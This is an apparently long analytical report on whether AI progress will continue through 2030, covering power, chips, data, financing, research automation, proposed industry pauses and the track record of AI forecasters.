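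Construction has gone faster than these delays might suggest. In 2024, Epoch AI expected single sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030. By July 2026, Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, already had about 1.1 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI. The 2024 study also expected that the best-supplied company could put about 8 gigawatts into one training run by 2030. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts across all its sites at the end of 2025 and forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. OpenAI could therefore have 8 gigawatts in total well before 2030, though the figures aren't directly comparable because it also needs some of that power to serve its users. Worldwide, AI computing draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

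The largest single site is nevertheless likely to stay about the same size for more than a year, although construction hasn't stopped. Epoch AI expects no data center to be meaningfully larger than SpaceX's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Two much larger ones, QTS Cedar Rapids and Meta's Hyperion, should then bring the record back to its trend by early 2028. Hyperion would have the computing power of about 3.7 million H100s, enough for 10²⁸ FLOP in 90 days at 35% utilisation. It would therefore reach the bottom of the range for a single site in 2030 about two years early.

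### Chips and memory

An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of very fast memory, and the factories that make the memory and join the parts are harder to expand than those that make the processors. In 2024, Epoch AI expected these two steps to limit chip production. Memory accounts for 63% of the cost of AI chip components, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

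Even so, chip production is ahead of the pace the 2030 projection required. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take almost 20 million H100s. If one developer could get a fifth of the world's chips, the world would need about 100 million for such a run to be possible. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, roughly two thirds of them that year. If annual sales keep growing 2.5x per year, the total will pass 100 million during 2027.

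That rate is already well below the roughly sixfold growth of 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. They may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by July 2026.

A chip shortage can restrict training even while production grows this fast, because paying customers need the same chips. In mid-2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that the number of tokens the world could serve was growing 3x to 4x a year, while demand was growing about 10x. The price of renting a chip had risen about 30% that year. When developers can earn more from customers for an hour of chip time, each training run costs them more in lost revenue. In that sense, the shortage was already constraining training in 2026, though it did so by raising the cost of training, not by capping its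 size.

### Data

Under the scaling law, larger models need more training text. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion tokens of text, excluding duplicates, which is over 30 times the largest training sets known in 2024. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough text for a model with 25 trillion parameters, which would take about 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP to train (6 × N × D). Because model size grows in proportion to the text, 30 times the text supports about 900 times the compute.

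In 2024, Epoch AI expected developers to reach this limit in about five years. Growth of 4x a year from Grok 4's level in December 2026 would bring them to it in mid-2030. If Grok 4's whole run had been pretraining at the same ratio, it would have used about 41 trillion tokens, or a twelfth of the web's text. A shortage of text therefore can't explain the disappointing training runs of 2024.

Good text is much scarcer than text in general, so developers may run short of it sooner. But Epoch AI estimates that images, audio and video could roughly triple the supply of training data, and models can write more training text themselves. This is why the table's range for data is so wide. RL also needs a different kind of data, namely tasks with reliable checkers, and the size of the web doesn't indicate how many such tasks developers can make.

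### The minimum duration of a run

Training proceeds in steps, and each step can start only after the previous one has updated the model's parameters. More chips allow a developer to process more text per step, but beyond some amount, the extra text improves each step very little. Beyond that amount, a larger run needs more steps and therefore more time.

Epoch AI considered an extreme case in which 11,000 km of optical fiber connects data centers across the US. Exchanging results would take about 110 milliseconds per step, which allows at most 240 million steps in 300 days. With 60 million tokens in each step, the model could still train on about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ tokens, enough for a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. When delays inside the chips and data centers are included, the estimated limit is between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP. Even if training compute grew 5x a year, it wouldn't reach that limit before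 2032.

The estimate covers pretraining. In RL, the model has to finish a task before it can learn from the result, and tasks are getting longer. If each attempt takes 14 hours, as Claude Opus 4.7's reconstruction of a bioinformatics toolkit did, a 90-day run has time for only about 150 successive rounds of attempts. Developers can ease this limit by starting new attempts before the old ones finish, or by rewarding partial progress. But more chips can't make a single long attempt much faster, so duration could restrict RL on very long tasks well before it restricts pretraining.

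### Money

A developer's compute can grow only as fast as its spending and the compute it gets per dollar allow:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in compute per dollar

Compute per dollar has grown about 1.49x a year since 2023. To quadruple its compute each year, a developer therefore has to multiply its spending by 4/1.49, or about 2.7. For fivefold growth, the factor is 3.4. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, which is close to $40 billion a year. The table starts from that figure and sets it beside the investment of the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*:

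| Year | One developer's spending, compute growing 4x | One developer's spending, compute growing 5x | Investment by all hyperscalers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $40 billion | $40 billion | $777 billion |
| 2027 | $107 billion | $134 billion | $1.1 trillion (forecast) |
| 2028 | $290 billion | $450 billion | $1.2 trillion (forecast) |
| 2029 | $770 billion | $1.5 trillion | $1.1 trillion (forecast) |
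| 2030 | $2.1 trillion | $5.1 trillion | $1.2 trillion (forecast) |

With fivefold growth, a single developer would need more money in 2029 than all the hyperscalers invest that year. With fourfold growth, this would happen in 2030. The comparison is rough, since developers mostly rent chips over several years while the hyperscalers pay for them up front. The flat forecast could also be badly wrong, because the hyperscalers' investment grew by 73% in 2025 and 87% in 2026. But $5.1 trillion is more than 4% of the world's current economic output, and even a large error in the forecast would extend fivefold growth by only a year or two.

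If spending does stay flat after 2027, the computing power the industry buys each year will grow only about 1.5x annually, from better chips alone. Taking a larger share of the world's chips, as the leading developers have been doing, only postpones the slowdown. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute. Their compute grows 4x a year while the total grows 3x, so they have about 80% within five years. If the total grew only 2.5x a year, they would reach that share in three. Epoch AI expects compute growth at the leading developers to slow within a few years unless AI dramatically speeds up the economy, though it doesn't expect progress to stop when that happens.

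The hyperscalers are already running short of their own cash. Their investment has grown about 70% a year while their operating cash flow has grown 23%, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*, which reports an analysis by Epoch AI. On those trends, investment should have overtaken cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. A year later it would exceed cash flow by 38%, and the companies would have to raise the difference from investors. Alphabet has already raised $85 billion by selling shares.

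Investors will keep paying only if they expect AI revenue to keep growing. It grew extremely fast until the autumn of 2026. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August. But at the end of November it was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's own expectations, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026).

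OpenAI has $130 billion in cash and expects to use up $45 billion in 2026. At that rate, the money would last almost three years, but it could run out much sooner if spending keeps growing. The company planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before. Another tripling would bring that to $150 billion, or three times its current annualized revenue. Forlini reports that OpenAI is also struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even though it has lowered both its target and its valuation.

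Two flat months at one company are weak evidence of a limit on the whole market. Forlini attributes the stagnation partly to the poor reception of GPT-6.2 and describes growing competition from Google and Anthropic, so some of the missing revenue may have gone to rivals. OpenAI says its annualized revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter.

Developers also don't have to pay for everything in advance. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building program that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The chipmaker Broadcom promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of this if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the protected debt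 but asked for 8.5% on the unprotected part, which would also be repaid last in a default.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, and good evidence supports this for sums of this size in the near term. But the arrangement only defers the cost to later years, when Anthropic will need the revenue to pay its leases. It also depends on a few suppliers with good credit. A one-gigawatt data center costs about $38 billion up front, so the roughly ten gigawatts OpenAI wants to add by the end of 2027 would cost around $380 billion, nearly eight times the debt in Epoch AI's example.

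### Can better methods make up for slower compute growth?

If compute growth slowed from 4x to 1.5x a year and methods kept improving 6x, effective compute would grow 9x a year instead of 24x. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 70% of the old pace. If methods improved only 1.9x a year, the low estimate, growth would slow to about half its old pace. A limit on compute would slow progress considerably but not stop it, as long as methods kept improving at the same rate.

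AI could speed up AI research. Claude has led 26% of the AI research and development work at Anthropic since August and takes some part in over 90% of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Pachocki thinks pretraining research could change as suddenly as mathematics did when one of OpenAI's models began solving one open problem after another. He notes that deep learning researchers have often missed simple ideas for years, though he accepts that their field depends more on experiments than mathematics does.

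That dependence is the main reason for doubt. Suppose a research project spends half its time on thinking and programming and the other half waiting for experiments. If AI did the thinking and programming instantly, the project would go only twice as fast. A company that added a million AI researchers but no chips would have far more ideas than it could test.

Ideas may also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Suppose each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the one before, and research effort doubles every year. Efficiency then doubles once a year. If AI suddenly made research ten times as productive, efficiency would double about three extra times, then go back to doubling once a year.

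The outcome changes if better methods also increase the amount of research. When a new method halves the computation that an AI researcher needs, a company can run twice as many of them on the same chips. If each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the last, efficiency then keeps doubling at a steady pace without new chips. If it takes only 1.5 times as much, progress speeds up, and if it takes three times as much, progress slows down. Nobody outside the companies has the data to tell which case is closest to the truth.

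Better methods also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, and a researcher with good judgment needs fewer experiments. Suppose AI chose experiments so well that a company needed only half as many to learn the same amount. If the company's computing power quadruples every year, the saving would equal six months of that growth.

Gains from choosing better experiments can't continue indefinitely, because a model that already picks nearly the best experiment each time has little room to improve. A method that works in small experiments can also fail in a full training run.

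There is little public evidence on how much a shortage of compute holds research back. METR found no clear bottleneck at Anthropic, but the company redacted the analysis, as *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out.

### Slowing down on purpose

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the AI industry to slow its work so that safety measures could catch up. The company has since made what it calls a commitment to pacing the frontier, which includes having outside evaluators work inside the company, according to a statement by McCandlish in ETV Bharat. It has also postponed a large pretraining run until January 2027. Its results so far show little sign of a slowdown. METR found that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as a year earlier, based on data collected in the weeks around Amodei's call.

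Pachocki at OpenAI has a more specific proposal, in which developers would agree on a first limit, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. The agreement would state what they had to achieve, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's chain of thought. Once they had achieved it, they would set the next limit. Pachocki thinks AI will also help with safety research, but probably not fast enough to make it safe to accelerate pretraining as much as possible.

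A company that slows down alone risks losing customers, and OpenAI's experience in the autumn suggests how quickly that can happen after one disappointing model. This is a strong reason to apply the limits to all developers. If the limits covered only loss, developers could still improve models in other ways, as Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4.5 and o3 showed. They could move their chips to RL and longer reasoning.

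An outsider could tell a chosen pause from a forced one by looking at several trends together:

| Cause | Developers' total computing power | Price of renting chips | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little power or too few chips | Grows more slowly | Rises | Falls more slowly |
| Too little money | Grows more slowly | Falls | Falls more slowly |
| An agreed limit on loss | Keeps growing | Steady or falling | Stops just above the limit at several companies |

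A short pause might not show up in outsiders' estimates of training compute. If compute grows 5x a year, a six-month delay puts the next large run a factor of 2.2 below the trend, and the estimates can easily be wrong by that much. If a company only delayed its releases and kept training, its public benchmark scores would flatten while its internal scores kept rising.

The end of a pause would be easier to see, because a developer keeps receiving chips and improving its methods while it waits. If computing power grows 4x a year and methods improve 3x, the first run after a six-month pause could use about 3.5 times the effective compute of the run it replaced. A chart of loss would show a flat stretch and then a sudden drop, much like OpenAI's record from 2023 to 2026. An analyst who fitted two lines to that chart would report an acceleration.

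## How do forecasters judge whether the trends will last?

Most forecasters start from a past trend and then ask whether anything will change it. Their forecasts in late 2026 differ by years, mainly because they disagree about how much AI already speeds up AI research. Some expect AI to take over that research in 2027, while others expect this in the 2030s or expect progress to slow as money and chips run short. Over the previous 18 months, most people who made numerical forecasts had underestimated progress.

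### Extending a trend line

The simplest method takes the latest measurement and assumes that it keeps doubling at a fixed rate. If a model's time horizon is h₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it is:

h = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

METR's data support a doubling time of about four months if the trend starts in 2023, and nearly seven if it starts in 2019. Starting from the 16 hours of Claude Mythos Preview, the two rates give:

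| | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| After one year | 8 times as long, 128 hours | 3.3 times as long, about 52 hours |
| After two years | 64 times as long, about 1,000 hours | 11 times as long, about 170 hours |
| Time to reach 2,000 hours, a working year | 28 months | 49 months |

The forecasts depend less on the starting point than on the doubling rate. If Mythos Preview's true horizon was only 8 hours, every forecast date moves later by one doubling, which is four or seven months. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, cut its assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using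 AI for programming.

The trend may also curve. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, beginning at four months, the horizon reaches a working year in 21 months and goes to infinity after 40. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call this a major weakness of forecasts based on time horizons, because people disagree strongly about the curve and so get vastly different dates. It is also unclear what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

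Forecasts from the same two data points can differ widely depending on the curve fitted to them. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research tasks in February 2026 and 26% in August, according to a UK AI Security Institute letter reported by Inc. Russia (2026). A straight line through 1% and 26% reaches 90% in late 2027, while an S-shaped curve through the same points reaches 90% by about February 2027.

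### Testing a method on the past

Forecasters can test a method by hiding the later data and checking how well the method predicts them. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six methods this way in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the first group and used it to predict benchmark scores in the second. They then fitted it to the first two groups and predicted the third, and so on.

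Two of the methods predict a score directly from the release date or the training compute, x, using an S-shaped curve σ:

score = σ(ax + b)

The other four first predict a model's general ability, z, with a straight line, and then predict the score from that:

z = cx + d, score = σ(ez + f)

For general ability they used one of two measures. One was the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. The other was PC-1, the single number that best summarises a table of benchmark scores. The typical errors for the best models at each date, in percentage points, were:

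| Measure of general ability | Predicting from release date | Predicting from training compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| PC-1 | 8.2 | 10.5 |

The two best forecasting methods both used the release date, probably because it reflects better training methods as well as more compute. But forecasting from dates assumes that whatever drove progress will continue at the usual rate, even if chips run short, so it cannot predict a plateau. The test was also short, with some periods covering only two months.

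Pimpale and colleagues then used release dates and Chatbot Arena ratings to forecast scores for January 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, they predicted 54% for models in a simple agent program and 87% for the best agents. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the leading models that month, scored about 81%. The 87% forecast was therefore about six points too high, a smaller error than the average in the back-test. The 54% forecast was more than 16 points too low, because several models on the benchmark's public leaderboard had passed 70% with a minimal agent program.

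Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* assumed that careful agent software would continue to improve models' scores by a large margin. In early 2025, such software could raise Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from about 33% to 62%, but newer models needed far less help. The paper notes that some of the team already thought its estimates were too conservative, because nearly all the data came from models without reasoning training.

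They also forecast that agents would match human experts on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, around December 2026. The 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. A method that predicts next year's scores reasonably well can still leave great uncertainty about when a particular ability will arrive.

### Modelling the research itself

The AI Futures Project uses a feedback loop to explain why progress should continue, which a trend line alone cannot do. In its model, researchers use chips to develop better training methods. Those methods, together with additional chips, raise effective compute. More effective compute makes AI better at programming and at choosing experiments (an ability the group calls research taste). The better AI then contributes to the research, and the loop repeats.

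A simple formula for the first step is:

research output ∝ L^α × K^(1−α)

L is the amount of research labour, human and AI, and K is the compute available for experiments. If α is 0.5, doubling the labour alone raises output by only 41%. To speed up research 1.7 times, AI has to multiply the effective labour by about 2.9 (1.7²). A company whose whole research effort has sped up 1.7 times has therefore automated far more than one whose employees each work 1.7 times as fast.

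The hardest number to set is how much effective compute an automated coder needs. The group originally inferred it from time horizons. In August 2026 it added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so the group extends the trend in uplift minus 1. For example, if uplift is 1.5 and the excess of 0.5 doubles every six months, uplift reaches 3 after a year.

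METR's November study of Anthropic then upset the model. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took it to mean that AI had sped up Anthropic's progress 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. They responded with several methods for dating a superhuman AI researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI:

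| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of their uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model's simulations that match a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

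In the last method, the model produces many possible futures, say 1,000, each with different assumptions. If only 40 of them show a 1.7x speed-up by November, the forecaster discards the other 960 and takes the median date from the 40. When Lifland and colleagues also required a 1.2x speed-up in May, the median date moved later because the remaining futures had slower growth.

Filtering makes sense if the right future was among the 1,000 and the evidence has identified it. But a result so unlikely under the model also suggests that the model may be wrong, in which case the remaining futures are wrong too. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the failure and reached no strong conclusion. The simpler trend extensions don't depend on the full model, and most of them still point to 2027, but they start from the same few months of data, much of it from Anthropic.

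METR researchers used a similar approach and got a much later date. METR's *Notes* describe a model by Thomas Kwa that simplifies the AI Futures model to eight parameters and predicts 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032. The five-year gap doesn't measure a disagreement over the same evidence, because Kwa published his model in February 2026, nine months before METR's study of Anthropic, and used a different milestone.

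### What if compute growth slows?

A forecast conditional on a compute slowdown needs a link between effective compute and ability. A rough one comes from recent trends. If compute grows 4x a year and methods improve 6x, effective compute grows 24x, while METR's time horizon has grown about 7x. The horizon then rises as effective compute to the power of 0.61, and that gives these possibilities:

| | Growth in compute per year | Improvement in methods per year | Growth in time horizon per year | Doubling time |
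|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both trends continue | 4x | 6x | 7x | 4.3 months |
| Only compute slows | 1.5x | 6x | 3.8x | 6.2 months |
| Methods slow as well | 1.5x | 3x | 2.5x | 9 months |
| Faster research makes up for slower compute | 1.5x | 16x | 7x | 4.3 months |

The third row is plausible because researchers need chips to test new methods. The fourth is less extreme than it looks, because on a logarithmic scale an improvement of 16x a year is only about 1.5 times as fast as one of 6x. Lifland and colleagues attribute a larger speed-up, 1.7x, to AI. If such a speed-up survived a chip shortage, capabilities could keep improving at their present pace with much slower compute growth, but if it depended on running ever more experiments, it would fade as compute growth slowed.

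Conditional forecasts can leave the direction of causation unclear. If forecasters expect poor progress when compute growth slows, they may think that fewer chips would cause poor progress, or that disappointing models would lead investors to stop paying for chips. We can use the forecast to predict the effect of a compute limit only in the first case.

AI systems can't yet easily solve this problem either. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, specialised AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. But about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it on conditional questions. The institute's experts expect gradual improvement and are preparing a new test.

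### Pooling many opinions

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs LEAP, a panel of experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events). All three groups forecast the same AI outcomes for specific dates, typically a benchmark score at the end of a given year. Researchers can take the median of each group's forecasts, which prevents a few extreme ones from dominating.

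Pooling cancels errors only where they differ. If n forecasters are equally good and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the error of their average, compared with one person's, is:

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The average of 50 independent forecasts has about 14% of the error of a single forecast. If the forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average has 71% of that error, and adding thousands more people hardly reduces it. AI forecasters read the same papers and watch the same charts, so their errors are probably highly correlated.

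A wave of shorter forecasts appeared in November 2026. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls METR's heavily redacted report the most influential new evidence behind them. If ten people each moved their date earlier after reading that report, their forecasts should not count as ten separate pieces of evidence. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who is among the most alarmed, agreed that the debate most urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence."

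### Where forecasters stood in late 2026

Eli Lifland and colleagues now think a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. Lifland's median had been about 2030. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their forecast depends on the acceleration at Anthropic being real, coming mostly from AI and continuing, but it doesn't require compute to grow faster than before.

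The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), which links such changes to AI speeding up research. Digg reports that in late November Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028. He means an AI that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can, which is a much lower bar than beating top experts.

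In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi accepts METR's findings and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. thezvi also criticises forecasters for reacting so sharply to a report that largely confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying. Many had expected less, however, including Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

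Ord expects smaller gains from RL starting in 2027, and Epoch AI expects growth in the leading developers' compute to slow within a few years. Naam argues instead that benchmarks overstate what agents can do now, because agents do much worse on real work. OpenAI describes humans as still central to its research. If Naam is right, AI could keep improving but take over research much later than the benchmark trends imply.

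Official bodies have mostly avoided predicting a single path. The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts wrote for governments, said in February 2026 that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. Progress could slow or level off if data or energy runs short, or accelerate if AI speeds up AI research. The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) describes four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates.

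The AI Security Institute's letter to the UK prime minister, published on November 30, leans further towards acceleration. It warns that AI systems doing AI research could substantially speed up progress as early as 2027. But it also says that too little compute, too little new data or AI's inability to interpret ambiguous results could slow progress. By its own account, this is conjecture, and many of its figures are the companies' internal estimates.

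### How good have the forecasts been?

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who writes about AI and sat on the LEAP panel, included his own forecasts:

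| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) score at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
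| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Forecasters were most wrong about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI's models did so in September 2026. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

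AI 2027 looks far better by this standard. Progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, which many readers dismissed as science fiction when it came out. The scenario underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

The optimists look much worse on a list of famous predictions. In September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* counted one success among five settled forecasts, which was that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that it would soon write 90% of code.

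The two records give different results mostly because of how they select and grade forecasts. The ledger lists the boldest claims and counts any that miss their deadline, even by a few months, as failures. Todd found that events company leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Most of those forecasts would count as failures in the ledger, but anyone who had planned around them would have been better prepared than someone who trusted the superforecasters.

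Anthropic predicted that AI roughly as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at about 6%.

### Does the record help with the next two years?

Most of Todd's errors have the same cause. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and Todd's forecasts were often halfway between that trend and the old one. If the old trend doubles every seven months and the new one every four, they give growth of 6x and 23x over 18 months. A forecaster who takes the midpoint on a logarithmic scale expects 12x. If the faster trend continues, that forecast is too low by about half on every question that follows the trend.

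Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test is about as large an advance as a rise from 10% to 20%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

Many forecasters have already switched to the faster trend, and some now assume that it will get faster still, so it would be a mistake to shift the forecasts of late 2026 earlier just because past forecasts were too slow. The AI Futures Project shows how easily a correction can go wrong. In early 2026, the group put autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034 because progress seemed somewhat slower than in AI 2027, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which relays a report from The Guardian. Within a year, the group had moved its forecasts sharply earlier.

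The record is also nearly useless for judging who would foresee a slowdown, because there wasn't one in those 18 months. Computing power, RL and research spending all grew throughout. A forecaster who always extended the fastest recent trend would have scored very well, and would continue to do so until the trend broke.

Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by late 2026. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania accepts that the people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were correct, which he thinks makes the lack of disruption more puzzling. Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the International AI Safety Report, pointed to the "enormous inertia" of the real world. So far, readers have less reason to trust the optimists' forecasts of how quickly the economy will change than their forecasts of test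 scores.
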